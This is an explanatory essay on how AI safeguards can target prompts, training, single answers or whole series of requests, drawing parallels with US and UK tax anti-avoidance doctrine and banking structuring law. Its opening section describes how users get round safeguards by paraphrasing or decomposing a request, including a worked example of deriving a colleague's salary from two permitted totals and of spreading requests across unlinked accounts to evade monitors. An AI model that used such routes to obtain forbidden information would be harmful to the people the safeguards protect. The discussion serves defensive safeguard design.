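# Rules on inputs versus rules on outputs when people route around AI safeguards

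## What a safeguard can regulate and how people route around it

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from producing something its provider or the law forbids. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer a written request (the prompt) with text. Safeguards range from the choice of training data to filters that block an answer before the user can read it. None of them is fully reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, notes that users can sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

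Both tactics are much older than AI. Taxpayers relabel transactions, and people with cash to hide split it into small deposits. Courts and legislatures have responded by judging arrangements by what they achieve (substance over form) and by making the splitting itself an offence (structuring). AI providers now face a similar problem in drafting rules, starting with what a rule should apply to.

### Four targets

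An *input rule* applies to the prompt alone. A *training rule* governs the data, computing power, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and safety training a developer uses to make a model. An *output rule* applies to the content of a single answer. An *aggregation rule* treats several requests or transactions as one.

Input and output rules usually rely on a classifier, a model that labels a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange as allowed or not. An aggregation rule needs a stateful monitor, which keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to assess each new one. Developers use all four kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists safeguards that include data curation, several training methods, content filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that track how a user behaves over time. It also lists tools outside these four kinds, such as watermarks,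 which help people trace AI-generated material.

### A chatbot that may not reveal salaries

Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot that can look up payroll figures. Company policy forbids the chatbot to reveal anyone's salary but lets it give team totals, which managers need for budgeting. An employee wants to know what a colleague, Dana, earns.

The chatbot refuses the direct question. The employee can then try *paraphrase*, which means rewording a request or an answer to change a safeguard's verdict without changing the meaning. For example, the employee could ask what the company pays Dana each year, without using the word "salary". The employee can also try *decomposition*, which means splitting a forbidden task into permitted parts and combining the answers. Suppose the chatbot gives the total payroll for Dana's ten-person team as $800,000 and the total for the other nine as $710,000.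 The employee can subtract to find that Dana earns $90,000, even though the chatbot never stated anyone's salary.

| Kind of rule | Version for the payroll chatbot | Reworded question | Two totals and a subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input rule | Refuse prompts that ask for a person's salary | Misses wordings that nobody foresaw | Misses it, since each prompt asks for a team total |
| Training rule | Train the model to decline questions about one person's pay | Catches wordings close to those in the training examples | Misses it, since the model has learned to give totals |
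| Output rule | Block any answer that gives one person's pay | Catches it, if the check covers meaning as well as digits | Misses it, since both answers are permitted totals |
| Aggregation rule | Refuse a total that isolates one person when set beside earlier totals | Adds nothing to a check on the single exchange | Catches it, if the provider can connect the two requests |

The output rule handles rewording better than the input rule because the employee can phrase the question in many ways, while a forbidden answer always has to convey the same fact. That advantage shrinks if the employee also gets the answer reworded. For example, a filter that searches for a dollar sign beside a name will miss a figure spelled out in words.

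A stricter rule that kept all payroll data out of the model's training would achieve nothing in this example, because the chatbot looks up the figures when someone asks. Cutting off the lookup would stop both workarounds, but the chatbot could then no longer answer the budget questions it was meant to handle.

Of the four, only the aggregation rule stops the subtraction while letting most totals through, and it depends on *linkage*, the provider's ability to tell that several accounts or sessions belong to one actor. If a friend in another department asks for the second total, each account's record contains one harmless question. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "linkable group", the requests that a service can associate with one another, from an "access coalition", the party that can pool the answers. One coalition may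 work through many groups, and one group, such as a shared account, may contain several coalitions. A monitor can therefore miss an attack by recording one attacker's requests under separate histories, or make harmless people look like attackers by merging the requests of strangers. Correctly linked requests can also be misleading, since a payroll clerk who asks for a total covering ten people in March and nine in April may only be recording that someone left.

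Reading each prompt more carefully would not help with that clerk. Asking for either total is a *dual-use request*, one that both harmless and harmful users have reason to make. Sun and colleagues point out that a better classifier cannot resolve this ambiguity if it sees only the current request. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a case of the same problem with more at stake. People seeking remote jobs under fake identities asked a model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, as thousands of honest applicants do. The paper concludes that detection has to work across separate requests and users, since no single prompt reveals the scheme.

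### What a rule measures and where it applies

The four targets describe what a rule measures. Rule-makers must separately choose where in the making and use of an AI system to impose it. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) distinguish seven places where lawmakers can intervene: chip makers, cloud computing providers, data suppliers, model developers, the companies that deploy applications, the platforms around them, and end users. They argue that upstream rules are generally blunter. A limit on chips or data restricts a capability without requiring anyone to examine particular uses, which suits the few harms that are the same in every context, such as the production of child sexual abuse material. But most capabilities are dual-use. For example, the ability that produces phishing emails also drafts marketing copy. A rule further downstream can single out the phishing, but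 it requires someone to monitor what people do with the system.

Safety training shows that a rule can be imposed at one point in a system and measure something at another. For years, OpenAI taught its models a refusal boundary, under which a model either complied with a request or declined it based on the intent the prompt appeared to show. The company imposed this rule in training, but the rule measured the prompt. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, shows how easily wording could change the model's response. The researchers gave o3, a model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It fully answered the one written in neutral engineering language but refused the one whose wording was slightly more suggestive of harm.

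Their replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, still operates during training but scores the answer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model produces answers and the training process strengthens those that earn a high reward. Each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response that severely violates the policy has *s* = 0 and receives no reward, however useful it is. A safe but useless response receives little. The model can therefore score well by answering fully where the policy allows it, or by giving general guidance and a reasoned refusal with alternatives where it does not. When asked the neutral version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the operational details and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. OpenAI's policy still takes the prompt into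 account, so a user who openly states an intention to cause harm gets a refusal even when the information is otherwise permitted.

The company with the payroll chatbot has the same choice. It could train the model to refuse suspicious questions, or it could reward answers that keep individual pay private. The second should hold up better when people reword their questions. Neither would stop someone from working out a person's pay by subtracting one total from another, because a scorer that sees one answer at a time would rate both totals as safe.

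### Rules, standards and the grey zone

In "input rule" and "output rule", "rule" means any requirement, but lawyers use the word more narrowly. For them, the content of a *rule* is fixed before people act, as with a duty to report cash transactions over $10,000. The content of a *standard* is decided after they act, as when a court asks whether avoiding tax was a substantial purpose of a deal. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases the distinction on this timing and finds that rules typically cost more to write, while standards typically cost more to interpret and apply.

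Any of the four targets can be regulated by a rule or a standard. "No answer may show a salary figure beside an employee's name" is a rule on outputs. "No answer may help someone work out what a colleague earns" is a standard on outputs. The answers given to the employee with two totals follow the rule but violate the standard. But the standard is hard to apply during a conversation, because every team total reveals a little about each member's salary, and someone has to decide how much is too much.

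Tax law has the most developed vocabulary for conduct that fits the words of a rule but defeats its aim. The UK government's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) defines *evasion* as deliberately failing to declare or account for what one owes, and adds that it is always illegal. Its glossary describes *avoidance* as bending the rules to gain a tax advantage that Parliament never intended. In American usage, *avoidance* is less pejorative and ordinarily means lawfully arranging one's affairs to owe less tax. A United Nations tax committee paper (2014) notes that people have not always used the two terms precisely.

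Some avoidance is plainly lawful because the legislature meant to leave the choice open. Other schemes follow the letter of the law but undermine its purpose, and their legality may stay uncertain until a court rules. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) notes that British law does not define avoidance and that many attempts at it have turned out to be unlawful. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) borrows the word "avoision" for these uncertain cases, in which the conduct complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and brings the actor some tangible benefit compared with ordinary compliance. In one of the paper's examples, the European Union began to regulate genetically modified crops, and seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to breed plants with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

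An employee who looks up the published pay band for Dana's grade is lawfully avoiding the chatbot's restriction, while one who logs in with the personnel director's password is evading it. Asking for the two totals falls between avoidance and evasion. The analogy with tax needs one adjustment, because most AI safeguards rest on a company policy or a provider's terms of use, and breaking those is often not an offence.

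### False positives and base rates

A safeguard strict enough to reach the grey zone will also stop people who did nothing wrong. The usual measure of this is the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless requests or users that a safeguard wrongly flags. Even a low rate can affect many people, because attackers are rare and nearly all users are harmless.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers. Its monitor catches 99% of attackers and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 99 attackers and 0.1% of the other 999,900 users, about 1,000 innocent people, so only one flagged user in eleven is an attacker. Perfect detection would add only one attacker to the list. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would help far more, but about half of the flagged users would still be innocent. Most flags are wrong because the base rate, the share of users who are attackers,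 is low. If 10,000 of the million users were attackers, the original monitor would flag 9,900 of them and 990 innocent people, so ten flags in eleven would be right.

The effect also depends on what the error rate measures. If 0.1% is the chance of error per request, and errors are independent, a harmless user who sends ten requests a day has about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged on any given day. Across the service, that is roughly 10,000 people a day. Real errors tend to cluster on certain subjects, so some users, such as the payroll clerk, are wrongly flagged more often and others hardly ever.

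A single average refusal rate can hide how often a defence blocks harmless requests that resemble an attacker's. Sun and colleagues set two limits when they test defences against decomposition: a defence may block at most 1% of harmless requests that ask for the same things an attacker needs, and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Users who send the first kind of request are hard to tell apart from attackers because they differ only in what they will do with the answer. Even the 0.5% limit allows 5,000 refusals per million unrelated requests.

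Better engineering can reduce such errors, but for some policies it cannot eliminate them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every possible output, whether it breaks the policy. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but idealised policies that depend on whether a statement is true, or on what a program does when someone runs it, are not. Any filter that blocks everything such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem is about possible texts, not how often they occur, and it sets no minimum average error rate, so a filter may still be right nearly all the time in ordinary use. The paper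 concludes that a ban that depends on meaning or effect is better written as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

A comparison of the four targets therefore has to cover both the attackers who still get through and the ordinary users who get stopped. The company could stop the curious employee completely by refusing every question about pay, but its managers would then have to draw up budgets by hand.

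## Substance over form in tax law

Whether a gain is taxed can depend on which statutory definition it meets, so taxpayers have good reason to meet a favorable definition on paper while changing as little as possible in fact. American courts respond with several doctrines of substance over form, and the usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's short opinion in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935).

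### Evelyn Gregory's reorganisation

Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares of another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had given them to her directly, she would have owed tax on their full value as a dividend.

She used a provision for corporate reorganisations instead. Freeman Law's case summary, *Gregory v. Helvering*, dates the creation of a new company, Averill, to 18 September 1928. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its shares to Gregory. Within days she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them for about $133,000. She deducted part of the cost of her original investment from the price and reported a capital gain of about $76,000.

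Every step fitted the words of the Revenue Act of 1928. Under the Act, a reorganisation included any transfer of part of a company's assets to a second company that the first company's shareholders controlled immediately afterwards. United Mortgage had transferred part of its assets to Averill, which Gregory, United Mortgage's only shareholder, controlled. The Act also let shareholders receive stock tax-free under a plan of reorganisation, and Gregory had received her Averill stock under such a plan.

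The Court still ruled against her. It accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits, and it set her motive aside. It asked whether she had done what the statute was meant to cover, which was to reorganise a corporate business. Averill had never done any business, and nobody intended it to. The Court called the arrangement "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

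Lawyers still disagree about how broadly that reasoning applies. On a narrow reading, the Court interpreted the word "reorganisation", which implies a real business to reorganise. On a broad reading, courts may disregard any empty step that produces a tax benefit Congress did not intend. The readings give different results when a statute uses a term unrelated to business reality, such as a filing date or a choice of legal form.

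### When several steps count as one

The *step transaction doctrine* lets a court combine formally separate steps and tax them as a single transaction. Courts use three tests to decide when to combine steps, and a single hypothetical case can distinguish all three.

Ana bought land for $200,000 that is now worth $1,000,000. She transfers it to a new company in return for all 1,000 of its shares. US law postpones tax on her $800,000 gain if she controls at least 80% of the company immediately after the exchange. A month later she sells 400 of the shares to Ben for $400,000, keeping 60%. If the exchange and the sale are separate, she owes tax this year only on the $320,000 gain from the shares she sold. If they are one transaction, she never had the required 80%, and the whole $800,000 is taxable now.

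The *binding commitment* test combines the steps only if Ana had a legal duty to make the sale when she took the first step. The *mutual interdependence* test combines them if the first step would have been pointless without the second, for example if Ana had no use for a company except to bring Ben in. The *end result* test combines them if she intended from the start that she would end up with 60% and Ben with 40%.

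| Facts | Binding commitment | Mutual interdependence | End result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana signed a contract to sell before the exchange, and the company was pointless without Ben | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| No contract, but the company was pointless without Ben | $320,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| No contract, and Ana wanted a company anyway to limit her liability, but she planned the sale from the start | $320,000 | $320,000 | $800,000 |
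| Ben made an unexpected offer a month later | $320,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |

The amounts are the gain taxable this year. Ana can easily predict the outcome of the binding commitment test, and she can easily avoid meeting it by leaving the contract unsigned. The end result test is harder to avoid but depends on evidence of her intent. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five neighbouring states, held in *True v. United States* (1999) that meeting any one of the tests is enough.

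Combining steps can sometimes help the taxpayer. In *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a telephone company offered its shareholders about 57% of a new subsidiary in 1961 and the rest in 1963. A tax exemption required the company to distribute at least 80%, so the shareholders wanted the two offerings counted together. The Supreme Court refused because the company had made no binding commitment in 1961 to a second offering.

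### The two conditions of section 7701(o)

Under the *economic substance doctrine*, courts ask whether a transaction did anything apart from saving tax. By the 2000s, the appeals courts no longer agreed on how to decide this. According to the U.S. Tax Court in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), some required both a real economic effect and a business purpose, others accepted either, and others weighed a range of factors.

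Congress settled the point in 2010 with section 7701(o) of the tax code. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effects on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, again apart from those effects.

A taxpayer who relies on an expected profit must show that the present value of the pre-tax profit is substantial relative to the present value of the expected tax benefit. An expected profit of $10,000 would count for little in a scheme that saves $2 million in tax, but it might well be enough if the scheme saves $15,000.

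Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, failed both conditions. He set up two small insurance companies, known as microcaptives, to insure his medical businesses. The businesses deducted their premiums, while the tax code let small insurers pay tax only on their investment income. Over the years in dispute, the businesses paid the captives just over $4.5 million. The businesses also kept their commercial policies, which covered many of the same risks for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. Patel proposed target premiums himself, aiming for the most he could deduct. The captives sent 51% of their premiums into a reinsurance pool, and much of that money came back within a year.

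The penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts with the return. It is a strict-liability penalty, so good faith and an adviser's favourable opinion are no defence, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025). The U.S. Tax Court, quoting an earlier case, said disclosure must give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) more than "a clue that would intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes". Patel had disclosed too little, so the 40% rate applied for 2014 and 2015. In May 2026 the same court approved penalties totalling 40% against the owner of a metal-coating business who had also used a microcaptive, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026).

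### Liberty Global's four steps

Patel's premiums did not legally count as insurance premiums, so the IRS could have collected the tax without the economic substance doctrine. A plan that complies with every provision it uses is a harder case. The Tenth Circuit considered such a plan in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America*, decided on 21 April 2026. For the appeal, the government did not dispute that the company had complied with the tax code's mechanics.

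The 2017 tax reform made American companies pay a yearly tax, known as GILTI (global intangible low-taxed income), on most profits of the foreign subsidiaries they control. It also created a deduction, in section 245A, that cancels US tax on certain dividends from foreign companies. Congress meant the deduction for earnings that were exempt from GILTI. But GILTI applied to a subsidiary's earnings only if the subsidiary still had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. If the owner sold the subsidiary before then, that year's earnings were not subject to GILTI and could still qualify for the deduction.

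Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, gave the name Project Soy to its plan for using this gap. The plan involved Telenet Group, a Belgian telecoms business, and its owner, Telenet Group Holding.

1. On 26 December 2018, Telenet Group reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which gave the holding company a large monetary claim against it.
2. The holding company bought a financing company from Telenet Group for $4. For US tax purposes, that company's loans to Telenet Group now belonged to the holding company.
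3. Telenet Group replaced some of its ordinary shares with debt and debt-like preferred shares, and changed its legal form. US tax law had treated it as a mere division of the holding company and now recognised it as a separate corporation. The law therefore deemed the holding company to have exchanged Telenet Group's assets for shares and debt, at a gain of $4.6 billion.
4. On 28 December, a Liberty Global subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to Liberty Global's British parent. The price was a $3.2 billion note, and the gain was $2.4 billion.

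The Belgian business stayed inside the same multinational group. When an owner sells a foreign subsidiary of this kind, the tax code treats the gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's earnings. The first three steps had created about $4.8 billion of earnings on paper, so Liberty Global could treat the whole $2.4 billion gain as a dividend and deduct all of it. The sale came three days before the end of the year, so GILTI did not apply to the new earnings.

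The Treasury tried to close the gap with a specific rule, a 2019 regulation that applied retroactively to 2018. Liberty Global at first complied and paid, then filed an amended return claiming the $2.4 billion deduction and sued for a refund of close to $110 million. The trial court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had issued it without first inviting public comment, so the government had to rely on the economic substance doctrine.

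### A majority that judged the plan as a whole

Liberty Global admitted that none of the first three steps meaningfully changed its economic position or served a substantial non-tax purpose. It disputed only whether the doctrine was "relevant". Companies are free to choose whether to incorporate a business, how to classify it for tax and whether to finance it with debt or shares, and a congressional committee report had described choices like these as basic business transactions outside the doctrine. The company argued that a plan built from such choices was also outside the doctrine.

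Two of the three judges disagreed. Judge Murphy held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit Congress did not intend, so complying with the wording was no defence. Congress can still reward transactions without economic substance, as it has done for a special kind of export company, but the judges found no sign that it meant to do so here.

The court also refused to examine each step separately. Section 7701(o) defines a "transaction" to include a series of transactions. The company had carried out all four steps within four days, and it conceded that it would probably not have taken the first three if it had not been contemplating the sale. That concession comes close to satisfying the mutual interdependence test, although the court was applying a different doctrine. The court also gave the practical reason that if one basic transaction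 made a whole plan immune, advisers would put one into every plan.

With the first three steps disregarded, only the sale counted for tax purposes. It produced a $2.4 billion gain, and there were no paper earnings to turn that gain into a deductible dividend. Liberty Global argued that the doctrine had to apply to all four steps or to none, but the judges declined to consider the argument because the company had not raised it in the trial court. They also did not decide whether a basic transaction standing alone is exempt from the doctrine.

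### Judge Eid's dissent

Judge Eid began with the statute's wording. Congress made the two conditions apply only where the doctrine is "relevant", and it told courts to decide relevance as though section 7701(o) did not exist. The trial judge had found no separate question of relevance, which would leave both provisions without effect. The majority called the issue a red herring. She thought the majority's appeal to congressional purpose gave the government "a blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked.

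Her second argument was that a general requirement for non-tax purposes would undermine the many provisions that invite people to act for tax reasons alone. Some of these provisions reward investment in clean energy, and others let businesses choose their own tax classification to make tax easier to administer.

She then drew a test from older cases. In her reading, courts had used the doctrine to interpret statutory words that depend on economic reality or motive: "reorganization" in *Gregory*, and in later cases "indebtedness", "owner" and "loss". They had not used it to override taxpayers' other choices. In *Cottage Savings Association v. Commissioner* (1991), the Supreme Court let a savings bank choose when to claim real losses, even though it did so through an exchange made for tax reasons that barely changed its economic position.

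Her test favours the company when applied to each step of Project Soy. The gain on the sale reflected real growth in a real business, and the choices of legal form, financing and sale date did not depend on motive. She also pointed out that the government would have taxed the earnings from the third step as genuine if Liberty Global had sold on 31 December, so it could hardly call them artificial because the sale took place on 28 December. In her view, it was up to Congress to close any gap it had left.

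The point about the two dates is a good one because the earnings were the same on both, but the majority's reasoning does not depend on the earnings being fictitious. The deduction was meant for earnings properly outside GILTI, and these fell outside it only through an accident of timing. *Cottage Savings*, as she reads it, can also be distinguished, because the bank in that case traded mortgages with unrelated banks, while Liberty Global dealt with its own affiliates and admitted that the first three steps had no meaningful effect. Because her method considers each step separately, it would protect plans made entirely of permitted steps, which the majority set out to prevent.

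In *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (Federal Tax Procedure Blog, 2026), the tax lawyer Jack Townsend sides with the majority. He argues that the older, judge-made doctrine would defeat the plan regardless of what "relevant" means in the statute.

### Relevance after *Patel*

Five months before *Liberty Global*, the U.S. Tax Court read the statute differently in *Patel*. It held that courts must decide relevance separately from the two conditions, and it expressly disagreed with the trial judge in *Liberty Global*. Judge Eid cites *Patel* to support her view.

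*Patel* supports her only in part. The court treated relevance as a separate question, as she does, but answered it by looking for similar cases. Earlier courts had applied the doctrine to insurance arrangements, including one much like Patel's, so it was relevant to his. The court did not limit the doctrine to statutory terms that refer to economic reality, and it said courts keep their flexibility to identify new contexts. A judge following *Patel* could still find that the doctrine covers Project Soy. The law firm Davis Polk suggests that the Tax Court could reconcile the decisions by treating congressional intent as the test of relevance. Meanwhile, the answer may depend on the taxpayer's location. The Tax Court follows its own precedent unless the appeals court for the taxpayer's region applies a different standard, so taxpayers outside the Tenth Circuit should be able to rely on *Patel*.

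Liberty Global asked for a rehearing in June 2026, and the Tenth Circuit refused on 17 August to rehear the case before either the panel or the full court (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, 2026). Three of the twelve judges listed, Hartz, Tymkovich and Eid, voted to rehear it. A petition to the Supreme Court was due in mid-November unless the Court allowed more time, and none was publicly known by early December. Davis Polk had thought the chance of review somewhat low because no other appeals court had yet interpreted section 7701(o) differently.

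### The British alternative

The American statute defines economic substance but leaves judges to decide when it applies. Many other countries have a *general anti-avoidance rule*, a statutory provision that lets the authorities cancel the benefit of an abusive arrangement even if no specific rule forbids the arrangement. The United Kingdom adopted one in the Finance Act 2013. It covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose and are "abusive", a narrower term than "avoidance".

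An arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the *double reasonableness* test. The tax authority, HMRC, must show that nobody could reasonably consider the arrangement reasonable. It is not enough that HMRC or a judge finds it unreasonable. Relevant factors under the Act include whether the result fits the policy of the tax provisions, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the plan was meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

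Project Soy would do badly on all three points, since its planners described the gap as a mismatch. Judge Eid defended the legal effect of the steps, whereas the British test is whether taking them was reasonable. Her opinion would therefore give limited support to a taxpayer in Liberty Global's position, who would no doubt cite it as proof that reasonable people differ.

The British rule has procedural safeguards too. HMRC must seek the opinion of an independent advisory panel before it cancels a tax advantage. The courts must take that opinion into account, along with published guidance that the panel has approved. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel found against a company that had used gold bullion to reward its directors. The British rule is harder to trigger than the American one, but it carries a larger penalty, which since 2016 has been 60% of the cancelled advantage.

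There is little direct evidence that general anti-avoidance rules reduce avoidance. *Tax Planning by Multinational Firms* (Johansson, Skeie and colleagues, 2017), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, compared company accounts across many countries. It found less profit shifting and higher compliance costs for companies where anti-avoidance rules were stronger. Its measure combines general rules with specific ones, such as limits on interest deductions, so the study cannot separate the effect of the general rules. Countries that adopt strict rules may also enforce all their tax laws more vigorously, which could explain some of the difference in profit shifting.

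Court cases are weak evidence about deterrence, because they involve only the people who went ahead and not the plans that advisers abandoned. They do show that the doctrine does not stop everyone. Patel formed his second captive in 2016, six years after Congress created the 40% penalty, when he knew the IRS was examining similar companies. Liberty Global took Project Soy through sixteen versions.

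### The objection that nobody can predict the result

Business groups criticized the *Liberty Global* decision mainly for creating uncertainty. The company warned in its petition of broad confusion among taxpayers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal* (2026). The *Brief for the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* objected that the ruling removes relevance as a guardrail. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the court gave no clear test of relevance, and that an integrated plan may now fail even if each part would normally stand.

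These complaints have some merit. A company that chooses debt over shares for tax reasons has long had good legal authority for doing so, but it now has to consider whether a court would see that choice as part of a larger arrangement. The second condition is also unsettled. Davis Polk points to a federal court in Michigan that upheld a drug company's tax planning and called the purpose requirement "not a demanding standard".

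Before Congress enacted section 7701(o), the committee reasoned in its report, which the Tenth Circuit quotes, that a system made only of rules cannot prescribe the right result for every transaction someone might devise. It therefore wanted standards to supplement the rules. This is the choice between rules and standards that Kaplow described, except that tax advisers are working against the rules, and the more exactly a rule marks its boundary, the more exactly they can plan around it. David Weisbach (1999), in *Formalism in the Tax Law*, adds that a general standard can make the rest of the law simpler. Without one, legislators have to write detailed provisions even for rare transactions, because those that are taxed badly soon become common.

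The uncertainty also affects some taxpayers more than others. An ordinary business with ordinary reasons for its actions is far from the boundary. Liberty Global knew it was close, because its executives had followed the Treasury's plans during 2018 and, before they completed the project, advisers told them that a regulation issued as late as June 2019 could apply retroactively and undo it.

A 40% penalty with no good-faith defence is still hard to justify when even judges disagree about where the doctrine applies. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2026) objects that the IRS has set no guidelines and has made its policy through litigation instead. In Notice 2010-62, the IRS said it would not issue general guidance on which transactions the doctrine covers. Britain's panel and approved guidance show that a government can keep a broad standard and still give taxpayers some warning. In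 the United States, taxpayers can protect themselves mainly by disclosing a transaction, which halves the penalty but also shows the IRS what to audit.

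## Structuring offences and aggregation in banking law

Courts apply the economic substance doctrine years after a transaction and to one taxpayer at a time. A bank has to act on the day of the transaction, so US banking law starts with a dollar threshold that any cashier can check. Under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970 and its regulations, banks, casinos and money transfer businesses must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. People can stay below the threshold by splitting their cash into smaller transactions, and lawmakers have since added three provisions to deal with this.

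### The $10,000 report and its supports

The basic document is the *currency transaction report*. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and identifies the person who handled the cash and anyone that person acted for. The report is not an accusation, and a grocer who deposits $11,000 of takings triggers one just as a drug dealer would. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the audit office of Congress, the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation.

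In 1987 the Treasury added a duty of *aggregation*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and together exceed $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, explains that all of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank, and that a weekend deposit counts on the next business day. If a restaurant puts $4,000 in the night safe each evening from Friday to Sunday, the deposits therefore count as $12,000 on Monday, and the bank must report them.

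Splitting transactions to avoid the report has been a separate federal offence since 1986. Section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code covers anyone who structures a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, helps someone else to do so, or attempts either. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another federal law or was structuring as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Under FinCEN's regulations, structuring can involve any amount of cash, at one or more banks, on one or more days.

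The last provision depends on the bank's judgement. Since the 1990s, banks have had to file a *suspicious activity report* on certain transactions that may involve a crime. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, a bank must report possible structuring when the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a reporting requirement. The bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the relevant facts.

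### Three deposits of $4,000

Suppose Rosa sells a van for $12,000 in cash and deposits the money in three parts of $4,000. Whether anyone reports her depends on how she makes the deposits.

| How the $12,000 arrives | Currency transaction report | Suspicious activity report |
|---|---|---|
| Three branches of one bank, same day | Yes, if the bank knows that all three deposits are for Rosa | Yes, if the bank has reason to suspect that she is avoiding the cash report |
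| One branch, on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | No, because no day's total exceeds $10,000 | Yes, on the same condition |
| Three different banks, same day | No, because each bank sees $4,000 | No, because each bank sees less than $5,000 |
| One bank, same day, with two friends paying their parts into their own accounts | Only if the bank knows that the friends are acting for Rosa | Yes, if the bank has reason to suspect that the three are working together to avoid the cash report |

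Rosa's guilt depends on why she split the money, so it is the same in all four cases. If she did it to prevent a report, she committed an offence even in the first case, where the bank adds up the deposits and reports her anyway, because section 5324 covers attempts. If she only wanted to avoid carrying $12,000 through the streets at once, she committed no offence in any of them.

Aggregation is therefore easier to apply than the offence, but it covers less. A bank can add up Rosa's deposits without knowing her motives, but it counts only those made at its own branches on the same day. The offence also covers deposits spread across several days or banks, but prosecutors have to discover them and then prove why she made them.

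Aggregation also depends on who counts as one person. In *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint?* (2012), a compliance adviser at BankersOnline considered a wife who deposits $4,000 in a couple's joint account while her husband deposits $7,000 in their company's account. The total is $11,000, but the bank need not report it, because different people made the deposits for different account holders. Companies with one owner can be harder to separate. FinCEN's guidance on common ownership discusses a man with three incorporated businesses who regularly used money from one to pay the expenses of the others. Separate tax numbers and accounts did not settle whether the bank should treat the businesses as separate.

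Banks disagree about how much information they must collect to aggregate cash transactions correctly. Of the banks GAO interviewed, some record the identity of everyone who handles cash, one starts at $500, and three large banks record nothing below $10,000. Aggregated reports can also be too broad. One large bank described reports with more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that large ones mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to trace. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify the aggregation rules, and FinCEN agreed.

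### What Waldemar Ratzlaf had to know

On 20 October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada. The casino gave him a week to pay, and he came back with $100,000 in cash. After a casino official told him that the casino and banks had to report cash payments above $10,000, he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each at several banks.

Prosecutors charged him with structuring. He plainly meant to avoid the reports, but the criminal penalty then applied only to a person "willfully violating" the provision, and he said he had not known that splitting the money was a crime. Most appeals courts had held that intending to avoid a report was enough. According to a Justice Department manual, the federal appeals court in Boston was the first to disagree, in a 1993 decision.

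The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Ratzlaf, five to four, in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), holding that the government must prove the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. Justice Ginsburg reasoned for the majority that people may have harmless motives for keeping a bank from filing a report, such as fear that it will make a burglary more likely or a wish to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

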